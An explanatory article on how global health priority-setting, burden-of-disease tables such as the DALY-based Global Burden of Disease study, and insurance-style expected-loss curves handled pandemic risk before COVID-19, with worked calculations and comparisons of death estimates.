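# How global health priority-setting treated pandemics before COVID-19

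## The problem of budgeting for a disease that is usually absent

Global health priority-setting is the practice of deciding which diseases, and which measures against them, get a share of a limited budget. Health ministries do this when they choose which treatments a public system will pay for, and donors do it when they split aid between causes such as malaria, childhood vaccines and HIV. By the 2010s, the field's familiar tools were estimates of how much death and illness each disease causes, comparisons of what different measures achieve for their cost, expert rankings, and the priority lists and budgets of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency. These tools work most easily on diseases that kill a roughly predictable number of people every year.

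*Pandemics*, a 2017 chapter by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues in the reference work *Disease Control Priorities*, defines an epidemic as illness clearly beyond what is normal for a place, and a pandemic as an epidemic that covers a very wide area, crosses borders and usually affects many people. The definition depends on geographic spread, so a pandemic can be mild. An endemic disease is one that is constantly present in a particular place. HIV/AIDS, which has infected more than 70 million people, began as a pandemic in 1981 but is now endemic, and its yearly toll is regular enough for ordinary priority-setting methods to work. Those methods are harder to apply to pandemics that arrive, kill and go away again, as influenza pandemics do.

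### Who made the choices

No single body set the world's health priorities. WHO could write rules, but national health ministries had to find the money to meet them. After slow reporting of the first SARS cases in 2003, WHO's member states revised the International Health Regulations at the World Health Assembly so that every member had to meet standards for detecting, reporting and responding to outbreaks. Madhav and colleagues report that many countries could not meet even the basic requirements.

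The World Bank shaped how global health researchers measured disease. Its 1993 *World Development Report* carried the first results of the Global Burden of Disease study, which now measures the damage from each disease in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs (one DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness). Researchers at the University of Washington's Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation lead the study today. The Gates Foundation, a private foundation that gives heavily to health programmes, also pays for much of this measurement, including the study's most recent mortality estimates, *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* (2025).

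Many poor countries would depend on foreign aid for surge capacity, the extra staff, beds and supplies that an outbreak suddenly demands. In 2017, Madhav and colleagues thought this workable for a local outbreak, but warned that the aid would run out in a full global pandemic, when richer states would put their own people first.

Ministries received a great deal of advice from abroad. *Priority-setting for achieving universal health coverage*, a critical review of such efforts, describes lists of cost-effective measures recommended for every country, along with global calls to action on how to divide a health budget. Some of this advice included a rule of thumb for what counts as good value, usually a multiple of national income per person. If the rule is too generous for the money available, a ministry approves more than it can afford, and some services are lost without anyone having decided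 to cut them. The review criticizes outside experts for putting much less effort into helping countries gather their own data and make their own decisions. A WHO resolution has since backed local priority-setting.

### What a choice costs

When a fixed health budget funds one thing, something else must be given up. *Aligning opportunity cost and net benefit criteria* defines the opportunity cost as the value of the outcomes forgone from the best alternative use of the money. Sampson, Leech and Garcia-Lorenzo (2023), in *Opportunity costs in health care*, explain a popular analogy in which health technologies are books on a full shelf, and the opportunity cost of adding a new one is the best book that no longer fits.

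Suppose a ministry has $10 million left and must choose between a round of measles vaccination and a laboratory network that could spot a new virus early. If it funds the laboratories, people will die of measles whom the vaccines would have saved. The field has long considered such trade-offs. According to *Cost–effectiveness thresholds*, health policy makers first adopted cost-effectiveness analysis to get the most health benefit from the budget they had, and some thresholds for good value are direct estimates of the health that patients lose when a provider cuts older treatments to fund a new one.

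If the ministry funds measles vaccines, its records will show them working within a year or two. If it funds the laboratories and no new virus turns up, it will have nothing to show for the money. If the laboratories catch a virus early and staff contain it, the public may never learn what they avoided. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a sequel they wrote after COVID-19, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues give this lack of visible results as one reason policy makers often prefer to prepare for frequent events over rare ones.

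### Two diseases with the same average

Expected value is the standard way to put a rare event and a regular one on the same scale. Take two invented diseases. Disease A kills 1 million people every year. Disease B kills nobody in most years, but each year carries a 2% chance of an outbreak that kills 50 million. The expected number of deaths per year is the probability of each outcome times the deaths it would bring:

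- Disease A: 1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000
- Disease B: (0.02 × 50,000,000) + (0.98 × 0) = 1,000,000

Over a long enough period, the two diseases kill the same number of people, but budgets cover much shorter periods. The chance that disease B does not occur for ten years in a row is 0.98^10, or about 82%. Over thirty years, a working lifetime in a health ministry, it is still about 55%, so an official would be more likely than not to retire without ever having seen the disease. In each year without an outbreak of B, the count of actual deaths would be 1 million for A and zero for B.

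Madhav and colleagues make the same point with a hypothetical graph of weekly deaths over about seven years. Deaths from an endemic disease rise and fall in a regular pattern throughout, while deaths from a pandemic disease form a single tall spike lasting about a year. The two diseases have similar average yearly deaths.

The example resembles published estimates. In their 2017 simulations, Madhav and colleagues found that an influenza pandemic occurs about every 25 to 30 years and kills more than 7.3 million people on average. They put the yearly average at a little over 230,000 deaths (dividing the rounded figures gives slightly more). Seasonal influenza kills at least 250,000 people a year, so on this estimate the two cause about the same number of deaths over time. The later simulations suggest that an event with the death toll of COVID-19 has a yearly probability of 2–3%, close to the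 2% in the example. Madhav worked for Metabiota, a company that dealt in epidemic risk, when the 2017 chapter came out, so part of the case for risk modelling comes from people who did it for a living. The inputs therefore deserve a second look, though this is no reason to reject the arithmetic.

The first of three problems in turning an expected value into a budget is that somebody has to estimate the 2%. Hospital records and death certificates give a fair idea of how many people disease A kills, but nobody can observe the probability of disease B. The expected toll is 500,000 if that probability is 1% and 2 million if it is 4%, so disagreements about pandemic budgets are often about which probability to use.

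Expected value also treats 50 million deaths in one year as no worse than 1 million deaths in each of fifty years. This may understate the harm of disease B, because a sudden wave fills hospitals, so that people with other illnesses die too, and shuts workplaces and schools. Someone who believes the sudden wave is worse will want to spend more on B than the average implies.

Equal losses do not call for equal spending, because the value of the next dollar depends on how much of the loss it can prevent. Suppose disease A kills a million people every year, and disease B kills a million a year on average, but only in occasional outbreaks. If $100 million would cut deaths from A by 5%, it would save 50,000 lives a year. Spending the same sum on preparedness against B (surveillance, laboratories, stockpiles, vaccine research) would save an average of 100,000 lives a year if it cut the outbreak's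 toll by 10%, but only 10,000 if it cut the toll by 1%. The money should go to B in the first case and to A in the second. A person can accept that pandemics are as deadly as malaria and still oppose a pandemic fund because they doubt that anyone knows how to spend the money well.

### The record of past pandemics

Historians and epidemiologists have only rough estimates of how many people died in the influenza pandemics of the last century or so. There are far more data for COVID-19, but its death toll is still uncertain. Reported deaths are a poor guide, because countries differed in how many people they could test and how doctors filled in death certificates. Statisticians therefore prefer excess mortality, which is the number of deaths from all causes during the crisis minus the number expected in normal conditions. It includes people who died because the pandemic disrupted their care.

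Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimated 14.83 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, with a plausible range of 13.23 to 16.58 million. That is 2.74 times the 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths that countries reported to WHO for those years. A good part of the estimate comes from a model, because only 100 countries had monthly national death counts, including just 6 of the 47 in WHO's Africa region. For India, which accounts for 4.74 million of the excess deaths, the team used records covering 17 of 36 states and territories. Even in countries with good records, the estimate depends on the baseline, which is the number of people expected to die without the pandemic. Germany's excess fell from 195,000 to 122,000 when the team replaced an unsuitable baseline.

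WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* puts excess deaths for the whole emergency, 2020–23, at 22.1 million, against 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths. Excess deaths peaked at 10.4 million in 2021 and fell to 3.3 million in 2023. By then testing had declined so far that there were about nine further deaths for each one that countries reported. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (Naghavi, Kyu and colleagues, 2025) estimates 18.0 million deaths from COVID-19 over the same four years. Part of the difference is probably because Naghavi and colleagues count deaths by cause, while WHO counts every death above the expected number.

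| Pandemic | Estimated deaths | Deaths per 10,000 people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 influenza | 20–100 million | 111–555 | Madhav and colleagues |
| 1957 influenza | 0.7–1.5 million | 2.4–5.1 | Madhav and colleagues |
| 1968 influenza | 1 million | 2.8 | Madhav and colleagues |
| 2009 influenza | 151,700–575,500 | 0.2–0.8 | Madhav and colleagues |
| COVID-19, 2020–23 | 22.1 million (excess deaths) | about 28 | WHO |
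| COVID-19, 2020–23 | 18.0 million (deaths by cause) | about 23 | Naghavi and colleagues |

The COVID-19 rates assume a world population of 7.8 billion. The influenza rows are estimates of direct deaths, so the lower COVID-19 figure is the closer comparison. Relative to population, COVID-19 was roughly five to ten times as deadly as the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, and far less deadly than that of 1918.

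At the end of 2019, an analyst averaging deaths over the previous hundred years would have counted three influenza pandemics, which killed 1.9 to 3.1 million people in total, or 19,000 to 31,000 a year. On that evidence pandemic influenza was a minor disease. Starting the period two years earlier, to include 1918, raises the average to between 200,000 and 1 million a year. One event accounts for nearly all of the deaths (statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed), so the estimate depends on whether the analyst thinks 1918 could happen again. People had reasonable grounds to differ. Doctors in 1918 had no antibiotics, antivirals or influenza vaccines, which made a repeat less likely. But Madhav and colleagues expected an equally severe virus to open an even wider gap between rich and poor countries than in 1918, because poor countries now lag further behind in medical care and their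 cities are more closely linked.

The 2009 pandemic had the opposite effect. Its toll was in the same range as that of an ordinary year of seasonal influenza, and it came after governments had been writing pandemic plans for several years because they feared avian influenza.

The West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–16 frightened the world, but it was not the kind of event that dominates expected losses. It killed 11,323 people out of 28,646 cases in ten countries, about one two-thousandth of WHO's toll for COVID-19. It also cost Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone around $2 billion. Madhav and colleagues class Ebola among the viruses that can cause regional epidemics but are unlikely to go global, because they spread slowly or health workers are likely to detect and contain them.

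Even a very large pandemic soon fades from yearly statistics. The Global Burden of Disease team found that global life expectancy for women fell from 76.3 years in 2019 to 74.7 in 2021, then returned to 76.3 in 2023. WHO estimates that overall life expectancy is still slightly below its 2019 level, with the Americas worst hit. On either estimate, a minister who looks only at the latest year will see very little trace of COVID-19, which killed around 20 million people.

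### Three possible answers

Before COVID-19, policy analysts were already describing pandemics as a "neglected dimension" of global security. There are three ways to interpret this apparent neglect, the third being that pandemics were not neglected.

The accepted methods for setting priorities may have undervalued pandemics. A disease that is usually absent causes no deaths almost every year, so a budget based on the previous year's deaths will give it almost nothing. If this is right, an official who followed the methods carefully would still have gone wrong, and the remedy is different methods.

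Another possible explanation is that the existing tools could have valued pandemics, but people did not use them that way. Nothing about a DALY or a cost-effectiveness ratio prevents an analyst from multiplying by a probability. Insurers had long done so for hurricanes and earthquakes, and emergency planners routinely considered the frequency and severity of floods. Madhav and colleagues say that this practice had generally not carried over into public health planning, and that the major epidemiology textbooks do not teach it. They think the missing probabilities help explain the pattern of panic and neglect, in which funding rises sharply after an outbreak and falls once it has passed. If they are right, better estimates should have made funding steadier, but the estimates would have changed little if politicians respond to fear and headlines regardless.

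The remaining possibility is that pandemics already received more than the evidence justified. Supporters of this view can point to the mild pandemic of 2009, the low average death toll for 1920–2019, and the children who die of measles and malaria while officials plan for a virus that may not come. Their argument rests mainly on opportunity cost, and COVID-19 does not refute it, because a single pandemic is weak evidence on whether the yearly chance was 1% or 3%. The high death toll also does not prove that earlier spending would have lowered it.

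Some preparedness, such as providing clean water, saves lives whether or not a pandemic comes, so the choice was also less stark than the argument implies. Madhav and colleagues judged the most cost-effective preparedness in poor countries to be core public health infrastructure, including water and sanitation, together with quick detection and containment of small outbreaks. The objection from opportunity cost is therefore weaker for some kinds of preparedness, but it applies fully to others, such as a stockpile of drugs that expire unused. The overlap with ordinary health spending also makes preparedness spending hard to total. The same chapter lists poor tracking of that spending among the main gaps in knowledge, and nobody can show that a budget was too large or too small without knowing roughly what it was.

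## How burden-of-disease counts treat a pandemic

The Global Burden of Disease study measures harm that has already happened. Its yearly tables rank causes as different as malaria, depression and road crashes by the disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) lost to each. A disease that affected nobody that year is counted as zero, no matter how likely it is to cause an outbreak the next year.

### The DALY step by step

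Deaths alone are a poor guide to harm, because some diseases disable people without killing them. Lymphatic filariasis, a worm infection that causes severe swelling, killed hardly anyone in 2002. It still cost almost four times as much healthy life as sleeping sickness, which killed 48,000 people. The DALY covers both kinds of harm. Mathers, Ezzati and Lopez (2007), in *Measuring the Burden of Neglected Tropical Diseases*, describe its two parts:

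- Years of life lost (YLLs) = number of deaths × years each person should have had left
- Years lived with disability (YLDs) = number of new cases × average length of the illness in years × disability weight
- DALYs = YLLs + YLDs

The "years left" come from a reference life table, which shows how long people would live in very good conditions. The original study assumed a life expectancy at birth of 82.5 years for women and 80 for men everywhere, so the death of a 20-year-old counts the same in Malawi as in Japan. The disability weight runs from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). Most of the people who set the original weights were public health professionals at a WHO meeting and at training workshops. They gave an attack of malaria a weight of 0.471 and blindness 0.6.

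A man infected at 17 with the slower form of sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease spread by tsetse flies, might die of it at 20 if untreated. *Incorporating Scale Dependence in Disease Burden Estimates* (Hackett, Berrang Ford and colleagues, 2014) uses a disability weight of 0.191 for the early stage, which lasts about two years, and 0.81 for the late stage, which lasts about one.

- YLDs: (2 × 0.191) + (1 × 0.81) = 1.19
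- YLLs: about 60, the years the reference table gives a man of 20
- DALYs: about 61

Mathers and colleagues report 1.43 million years of life lost (YLLs) and 96,000 years lived with disability (YLDs) from sleeping sickness worldwide in 2002, or 1.53 million DALYs. The YLLs come to only about 30 per death because the study at that time adjusted the lost years in two ways.

The original Global Burden of Disease study discounted lost years of life, so that each year counted for 3% less for every year it lay in the future. The formula is (1 − e^(−0.03L)) / 0.03, where L is the number of years lost, and it turns 60 years into 28. Christopher Murray of Harvard and Alan Lopez of WHO, who led the study, wanted disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) to match cost-effectiveness analysis, which also discounts, and they did not want deaths among the young to dominate the totals. They also worried that,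 without discounting, a research programme with any chance of ending a disease for good would have an infinite expected benefit, which would imply that health ministries should spend everything on it.

The study also weighted years by age, counting a year lived at age x as 0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x). This weight peaks at about 1.5 at age 25 and is below 1 for young children and people over about 55. Murray and Lopez based it on economic productivity and on surveys suggesting that people value a young adult's year more highly than a child's or an old person's.

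Both adjustments drew heavy criticism and were eventually dropped. The estimates for 2001 kept the discount but weighted all ages equally. The 2010 round dropped the discount too, to make DALYs simpler to calculate and interpret, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. WHO did the same in its estimates, and adopted a reference table with a life expectancy of 92, the highest that forecasters expect any country to reach by 2050.

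| Version | DALYs for a death at birth | DALYs for a death at age 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 estimates: 3% discount and age weights | 33 | 35 |
| 2001 estimates: 3% discount only | 30 | 28 |
| WHO's later estimates: no discount, no age weights | 92 | about 72 |

(The 1990 and 2001 figures apply the formulas to the original reference table for men.)

These choices affect how large a pandemic's burden appears. The original age weights would have assigned an especially high burden to a virus that killed young adults, as the 1918 influenza did. The 2010 round of the Global Burden of Disease study also began to calculate years lived with disability from the number of people living with a condition in a given year. The older method would count all the future disability from a case of long COVID in the year of infection, whereas the newer one spreads it over the years in which the patient is ill.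 Under every version of the formula, a disease with no cases and no deaths has a burden of zero.

### From the World Bank to the last round before COVID-19

The World Bank commissioned the Global Burden of Disease study in 1992. According to *The evolution of the Global Burden of Disease framework*, the Bank combined the results with research on cost-effectiveness to recommend packages of care for countries at different stages of development. The counts of harm were therefore used from the start to argue for how money should be spent. Murray, Lopez and a network of more than 100 scientists covered over 100 diseases and injuries in eight regions. Many health officials were used to death statistics and were surprised that depression ranked fourth among causes of disease burden.

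The study's later history is partly a rivalry between WHO and Murray. *History of global burden of disease assessment at the World Health Organization* (Mathers, 2020) covers it from one side, since Mathers ran WHO's burden work from 2002 to 2018. Murray moved to WHO in 1998, and the agency published yearly updates. He left in 2003 and argued that WHO should not produce these numbers, because they were used to judge its own departments and its member states pressed it to accept flattering data. In 2007 he became head of the new Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which had a ten-year grant of $105 million from the Gates Foundation. WHO joined the institute's first round, GBD 2010, but withdrew before publication because it could not get full access to the data and methods. WHO published its own series from 2013.

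The institute and WHO then published separate figures, which sometimes differed widely. For 2010 the institute estimated 1.24 million malaria deaths and WHO 655,000. In 2018 the two bodies agreed to work towards a single study. The last round before the pandemic, GBD 2019, covered 369 diseases and injuries in 204 countries and territories.

The disagreement over malaria shows how much of the count comes from models, even for a disease that kills every year. Mathers and colleagues explain that Murray and Lopez developed ways of estimating poorly recorded diseases so that nobody would treat missing data as zero burden. A future pandemic still counts as zero because the count covers only what has happened, and better data cannot change that.

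### How a cause gets a row and a rank

*Global burden of 369 diseases and injuries in 204 countries and territories* describes the study's list of causes as "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive", meaning that each death belongs to exactly one cause and the causes add up to the total. The causes form a hierarchy, with three broad groups at the top (infectious, maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions; non-communicable diseases; injuries) and several hundred specific causes at the bottom. Causes are ranked by their DALYs in a given year. In 2002, conditions around birth ranked first with 97 million DALYs, followed by lower respiratory infections with 91 million and HIV/AIDS with 84 million.

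The study's models fit smooth trends through patchy records, so a sudden spike in deaths from a war, earthquake or epidemic would distort the trend for other years. The study's team therefore handles these events separately and calls them "fatal discontinuities" or shocks. *Global, regional, and national life expectancy, all-cause mortality, and cause-specific mortality*, from the 2015 round, lists pandemics among them, along with wars, natural disasters, wildfires and major transport accidents. The team first estimated mortality without the shocks, then added the deaths back using counts from international databases.

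The rules became more precise over time. In the 2016 round, *Global, regional, and national under-5 mortality, adult mortality, age-specific mortality* defines a shock as an abrupt increase of more than one death per million people, or an event that killed more than 100. The epidemic diseases that qualified were Ebola, cholera and meningococcal meningitis. A year later the team lowered the minimum death count to 25 and used news reports to fill gaps for recent events, according to *Global, regional, and national age-sex-specific mortality for 282 causes of death*. The method was therefore quite sensitive to outbreaks, but it counted only those that had already happened.

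The papers also acknowledge the method's limits. *Global age-sex-specific fertility, mortality, healthy life expectancy (HALE), and population estimates*, from the 2019 round, states that nobody can model shocks because they "do not have a predictable time trend". Their timing is unpredictable, but that does not rule out estimating their frequency, as planners do for floods.

### What the tables left out

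In *Disease Control*, Jamison, Jha and Bloom (2008) used the study's 2001 estimates to advise the Copenhagen Consensus, a project that asks economists to compare ways of spending money on global problems. Their table for low- and middle-income countries shows 37.8 million deaths among people aged five and over. The infectious causes it lists separately are AIDS (2.2 million deaths), tuberculosis (1.5 million) and respiratory infections (1.5 million). Because the table counts only deaths in 2001, it would have included a pandemic that struck that year, but it has no row for a future one. The paper names the "evolving nature of microbial threats" as one source of the challenges facing health policy, but the example it develops is HIV, which was already spreading.

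HIV also shows how quickly a disease missing from burden tables can become a major burden. A table from the 1970s would not have listed it, but by 2002 it was the third-largest cause of lost health in the world.

The table shows the burden observed in one year but not the risk, which Madhav and colleagues define as a combination of what can happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. One year's burden is a good guide to the risk from tuberculosis but a poor guide to the risk from a pandemic.

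How much it matters that burden-of-disease tables have no row for pandemics depends on how many deaths pandemics are expected to cause. Madhav and colleagues' 2017 estimate for influenza pandemics alone would not have ranked among the world's top twenty causes of death in 2002. Their later simulations produced a much higher average for respiratory pandemics, 2.5 million deaths a year, which would have ranked sixth.

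A burden of zero can also result from successful spending. Jamison and colleagues estimate that smallpox killed about 3 million people in 1950 and none in 1979, after a worldwide vaccination campaign. Burden tables record the harm that remains after existing efforts, so they cannot show how much harm would return if those efforts stopped.

### The forecasts to 2040

The tables describe the past, so future pandemics would most likely appear in the study's forecasts. The main forecast before COVID-19, *Forecasting life expectancy, years of life lost, and all-cause and cause-specific mortality* (Foreman, Marquez and colleagues, 2018), covered 250 causes of death in 195 countries and territories up to 2040. For nearly all the causes, the model combined changes in risk factors such as smoking and blood pressure, a measure of social and economic development, and any trend these did not explain.

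Foreman and colleagues' model did not include a pandemic on the scale of 1918. They say so in their discussion, and add that one would "substantially increase mortality in any given year". The model extended existing trends, so it would not have produced a new pandemic.

The forecasters did have a method for rare events, which they used for war and natural disasters. For each future year, they made 1,000 random draws from the death rates a country had experienced between 1950 and 2016, then adjusted for development. For Haiti, this amounted to including one sixty-seventh of the 2010 earthquake's death rate in every year. They called the approach overly simplified, but it is a rough way of calculating an expected annual loss.

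Applying this approach to influenza would have helped only a little. The record began in 1950, so it left out the 1918 pandemic, and the average yearly toll it gives is less than 0.1% of the 54.7 million deaths from all causes in 2016.

The usual check on a forecast could not have exposed the omission of pandemics either. Foreman and colleagues fitted their model to data for 1990–2006 and compared its predictions with outcomes in 2014–16, where it did better than the standard demographic method. No influenza pandemic occurred in those three years, so leaving pandemics out did not make the predictions less accurate.

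Foreman and colleagues forecast that deaths from all infectious, maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions would fall from 10.6 million in 2016 to 9.0 million in 2040. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 alone killed 9.42 million people in 2021. In Foreman and colleagues' "worse health" scenario, in which risk factors and development went badly everywhere, women's global life expectancy was 75.2 years in 2040. The actual figure was already slightly below that in 2021, though well within the scenario's margin of error.

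### COVID-19 enters the table

COVID-19 ranked first in the 2021 round, having been absent from the list two years earlier. Ferrari, Santomauro and colleagues (2024), in *Global incidence, prevalence, years lived with disability (YLDs), disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs)*, estimate that it caused 212.0 million DALYs in 2021, about 7% of the world total. Ischaemic heart disease came next with 188.3 million, then disorders of newborns with 186.3 million and stroke with 160.4 million. The team had to add a new category at the top level of the hierarchy, beside the three broad groups, for other health losses linked to the pandemic.

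COVID-19 deaths then fell almost as fast as they had risen, to 797,000 in 2023 as estimated by Naghavi and colleagues. Someone setting priorities from the 2019 table would have given COVID-19 nothing, while someone using the 2021 table would have put it ahead of heart disease. Neither table is a good guide to how much to spend on the next pandemic.

### Description or priority list?

In the study's defence, it never set out to measure future risk. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, the latest round, describes the work as "a global audit of the state of world health", and an audit would not normally include disasters that have not happened. Keeping shocks out of the trends is also statistically sound, because the Haitian earthquake would otherwise have distorted the estimates for ordinary years. Foreman and colleagues stated which dangers they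 had left out, including drug-resistant infections and most effects of climate change. They also left out possible medical breakthroughs, so the omissions would not all have biased their results in the same direction.

This defence works for the tables themselves, but less well for the way people used them, including the people who made them. The sentence that describes the latest round as an audit also gives its purpose as informing public health priorities. *The Global Burden of Disease Assessments*, a 2007 paper on WHO's role, presents the DALY as a way for policy makers to compare diseases and set priorities. Mathers and colleagues report that the rankings led WHO to put more effort into tobacco control and injury prevention. Jamison and colleagues used the size of a disease's burden as one criterion for choosing the best investments. Foreman and colleagues left out a major pandemic and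 advised most governments to plan for a continued shift towards non-communicable diseases.

That advice may well have been right, because heart disease and diabetes were growing and treatable. But the forecast could not show that non-communicable diseases deserved priority over pandemics, because its model left pandemics out. Ferrari and colleagues, writing after COVID-19, kept the emphasis on non-communicable diseases and added that governments should prioritise planning for pandemics.

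Some health economists had argued since the 1990s that burden was the wrong basis for priorities. They held that a ministry needs to know only how much health the next dollar would buy from each available measure, not the total size of the problem. If ministries had worked this way, the missing row for pandemics would have done little harm. Mathers and colleagues replied that nobody in the study's tradition wanted to set priorities by burden alone, and that its users also needed evidence on cost-effectiveness, fairness and social values. They also said the economists' view had "little credibility among policy makers", who wanted to know what was making people ill. This is a fair reply to the economists, but it weakens the defence of the tables. If officials consider the size of a problem regardless of economists' advice, a threat with no burden estimate starts at a disadvantage.

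The size of the disadvantage is harder to establish. Looking back in 2020, Mathers thought DALYs had not seemed very relevant to the United Nations' health goals, and that WHO had concentrated on death rates and targets for particular diseases. The claim about tobacco and injuries comes from people who worked on the estimates, and they give no figures for how much funding shifted.

Hackett and colleagues describe how a low count could do damage. Estimates of the global burden of sleeping sickness fell from 1.82 million DALYs in 2000 to 560,000 in 2010. Specialists warned that donors might respond by cutting money for surveillance and control, and that the disease could then return. National averages also hid severe local burdens. Uganda lost about 486 DALYs per 100,000 people a year to the disease, but three of its districts lost more than 5,000, a rate comparable to the national burden of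 malaria or HIV/AIDS. Similarly, a table for a single year can hide a disease whose harm is concentrated in a few years.

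## How the expected loss from pandemics is calculated

Insurers have long had to estimate expected losses from rare events, which burden tables do not do. A company that insures houses against flooding must set this year's premium even though most of the houses will stay dry and last year's claims are a poor guide. Its actuaries use a curve that shows how likely a loss of each size is. In the 2010s, a few economists and epidemic modellers began to use such curves for pandemics.

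### The insurer's curve

The exceedance probability of a loss is the chance that an event at least that severe begins in a given year. Its curve against severity slopes downwards because large events are rarer than small ones. The return period is one divided by the exceedance probability, so an event with a 1% yearly chance has a return period of 100 years. People easily misread the term, since two such events can occur in the same decade. Madhav and colleagues warn that officials may take a long return period as a reason to put off the problem.

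The expected annual loss is the area under the curve. If only two pandemics were possible, one that kills 5 million people (a 4% chance each year) and one that kills 50 million (a 1% chance), the expected loss would be 200,000 + 500,000 = 700,000 deaths a year.

- The chance of at least 5 million deaths is 5%, so the first 5 million deaths contribute 5,000,000 × 0.05 = 250,000.
- The chance of 50 million deaths is 1%, so the next 45 million contribute 45,000,000 × 0.01 = 450,000.

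The total is 700,000 expected deaths a year. Multiplying each pandemic's toll by its probability and adding the results gives the same answer (200,000 + 500,000). If r(s) is the yearly chance that severity exceeds s, the expected annual loss is the integral of r(s) from zero to infinity.

The same probabilities give the risk over a longer period. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of at least one event in y years is 1 − (1 − p)^y. A 4.2% yearly chance becomes 35% over ten years and 66% over twenty-five. The formula assumes that the yearly chance stays constant and that each year is independent of the others.

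### The influenza estimate of Fan, Jamison and Summers

*Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2018) applied this method to influenza. Victoria Fan is a health economist, Dean Jamison is the economist who had advised the Copenhagen Consensus, and Lawrence Summers is a former US Treasury secretary. Their earlier paper, *The Inclusive Cost of Pandemic Influenza Risk* (2016), shows more of the calculation.

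The calculation uses two classes of pandemic. A moderate pandemic kills fewer than 10 people per 10,000, and a severe one kills 10 or more. The historical record used for the moderate class contains six influenza pandemics since 1700, with death rates of 3 to 8 per 10,000. Assuming two moderate pandemics per century, or 0.02 a year, with an average of 2.5 deaths per 10,000 people, gives 0.02 × 2.5 = 0.05 expected deaths per 10,000 people a year.

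History could not do the same for the severe class, because 1918 was the only example. Fan and colleagues turned to AIR Worldwide, a firm that sells catastrophe models to insurers. They had access only to some of its results, and those covered the United States, so they fitted a curve to the American figures:

r(s) = [1 + m(1 − f)s]^−(1 + 1/(1 − f))

Here s is the number of American deaths per 10,000 people, 1/m is the average severity, and a smaller f means a heavier tail. Their fit gave m = 1.8 and f = −2, which reduces the formula to (1 + 5.4s)^−1.33. They compared it with an exponential curve, which has a much lighter tail.

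| US deaths per 10,000 | Approximate deaths worldwide | Return period, AIR model | Return period, heavy-tailed curve | Return period, exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | over 7 million | not given | 63 years | 10 years |
| 8.8 (like 1918) | 21–33 million | 100–200 years | 175 years | 150 years |
| 30 | perhaps 100 million | 1,000 years | 875 years | 27 million years |

The two curves give nearly the same probability for a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. For a pandemic three to four times worse, the annual probability is practically zero on the exponential curve and about 1 in 900 on the heavy-tailed curve. The heavy-tailed curve's good fit to the AIR figures is weak evidence for it, because Fan and colleagues fitted it to AIR's results.

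The area under the curve beyond 4 deaths per 10,000 is the American contribution from severe pandemics, which they put at 0.18 per 10,000 a year. (Solving the integral exactly gives 0.20, which would add about 60,000 deaths to the world total.) To get from America to the world, they assumed that death rates would be 4 times as high in upper-middle-income countries as in rich ones, 7 times as high in lower-middle-income countries and 10 times as high in the poorest. Weighted by population, the world average is 0.93. The final step is short:

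- Severe pandemics: 0.93 deaths per 10,000 people a year
- Moderate pandemics: 0.05 per 10,000
- Total: 0.98 per 10,000 × 7.35 billion people = about 720,000 deaths a year

Their range is 430,000 to 1 million. The multipliers affect the estimate far more than the rounding of the integral does. If every country had the death rate of rich countries, severe pandemics would account for about 130,000 expected deaths a year instead of 680,000. Fan and colleagues had good reason to expect higher death rates in poorer countries, since India had about 14 million deaths in 1918, with 18% of the world's people. But China's death rate that year was low. COVID-19 didn't clearly follow this pattern either, since WHO's estimates for 2020–21 show fewer excess deaths per head in sub-Saharan Africa than in the rich countries around the North Atlantic. Africa's young population and incomplete death records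 explain some of this, though nobody knows how much.

### The price of the deaths

Earlier studies had mostly counted lost income. In 2016, a commission on global health risks used this approach to estimate a loss of about $60 billion a year. Fan and colleagues also put a money value on the deaths. They used the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from the extra pay people demand for slightly more dangerous jobs or from questionnaires about similar trade-offs.

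For high-income countries, the calculation valued an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death for one year at 1.6% of average income. Across 10,000 people, that comes to 160 years of average income per death. In the poorest countries the figure was 0.7%, or 70 years of a much smaller income. These values were then adjusted for age, so that a death at 20 counted for more than a death at 60. In high-income countries, 0.2 expected deaths per 10,000 people a year, multiplied by 1.6%, gives an annual loss of about 0.3% of national income. In lower-middle-income countries the annual loss is 1.6% of national income.

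The 2018 article gives a world total of about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of global income, and describes it as covering both deaths and lost income. The 2016 paper puts the deaths alone at $490 billion and adds $80 billion of lost income, for a total of $570 billion, or 0.7%. In both totals, most of the loss comes from the value that Fan and colleagues assigned to lives. They acknowledge that such valuations are controversial and that their estimates of future pandemics are "relatively crude". They also left out the harm from non-fatal illness.

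They compared the result with estimates of the damage from global warming, which range from 0.2% to 2% of global income. Pandemic influenza falls towards the lower end. The comparison somewhat overstates the relative loss from pandemics, because many of the climate estimates do not explicitly value deaths.

About 95% of the expected cost in the 2016 paper comes from pandemics that would kill more than 7 million people. Fan and colleagues concluded that governments should prepare mainly for a severe influenza pandemic. This conclusion depends on the paper's estimates of how likely the most severe pandemics are, which came largely from a commercial model.

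### A hundred thousand versions of next year

In 2017, Madhav and colleagues estimated pandemic influenza deaths at a little over 230,000 a year, about a third of the figure from Fan, Jamison and Summers. Fan and colleagues acknowledged the difference in a longer chapter but kept their own number, which they called conservative because other researchers had discussed much worse pandemics.

In 2025 Madhav's team published new simulations in the fourth edition of *Disease Control Priorities*. They gave each unknown quantity in their model a range of possible values, drew a value for each, and simulated the resulting virus spreading between linked populations around the world. The spread depended on travel, each population's vulnerability, medical technology, preparedness and control measures. Repeating this millions of times produced a catalogue of 100,000 simulated years, each a possible version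 of the coming year.

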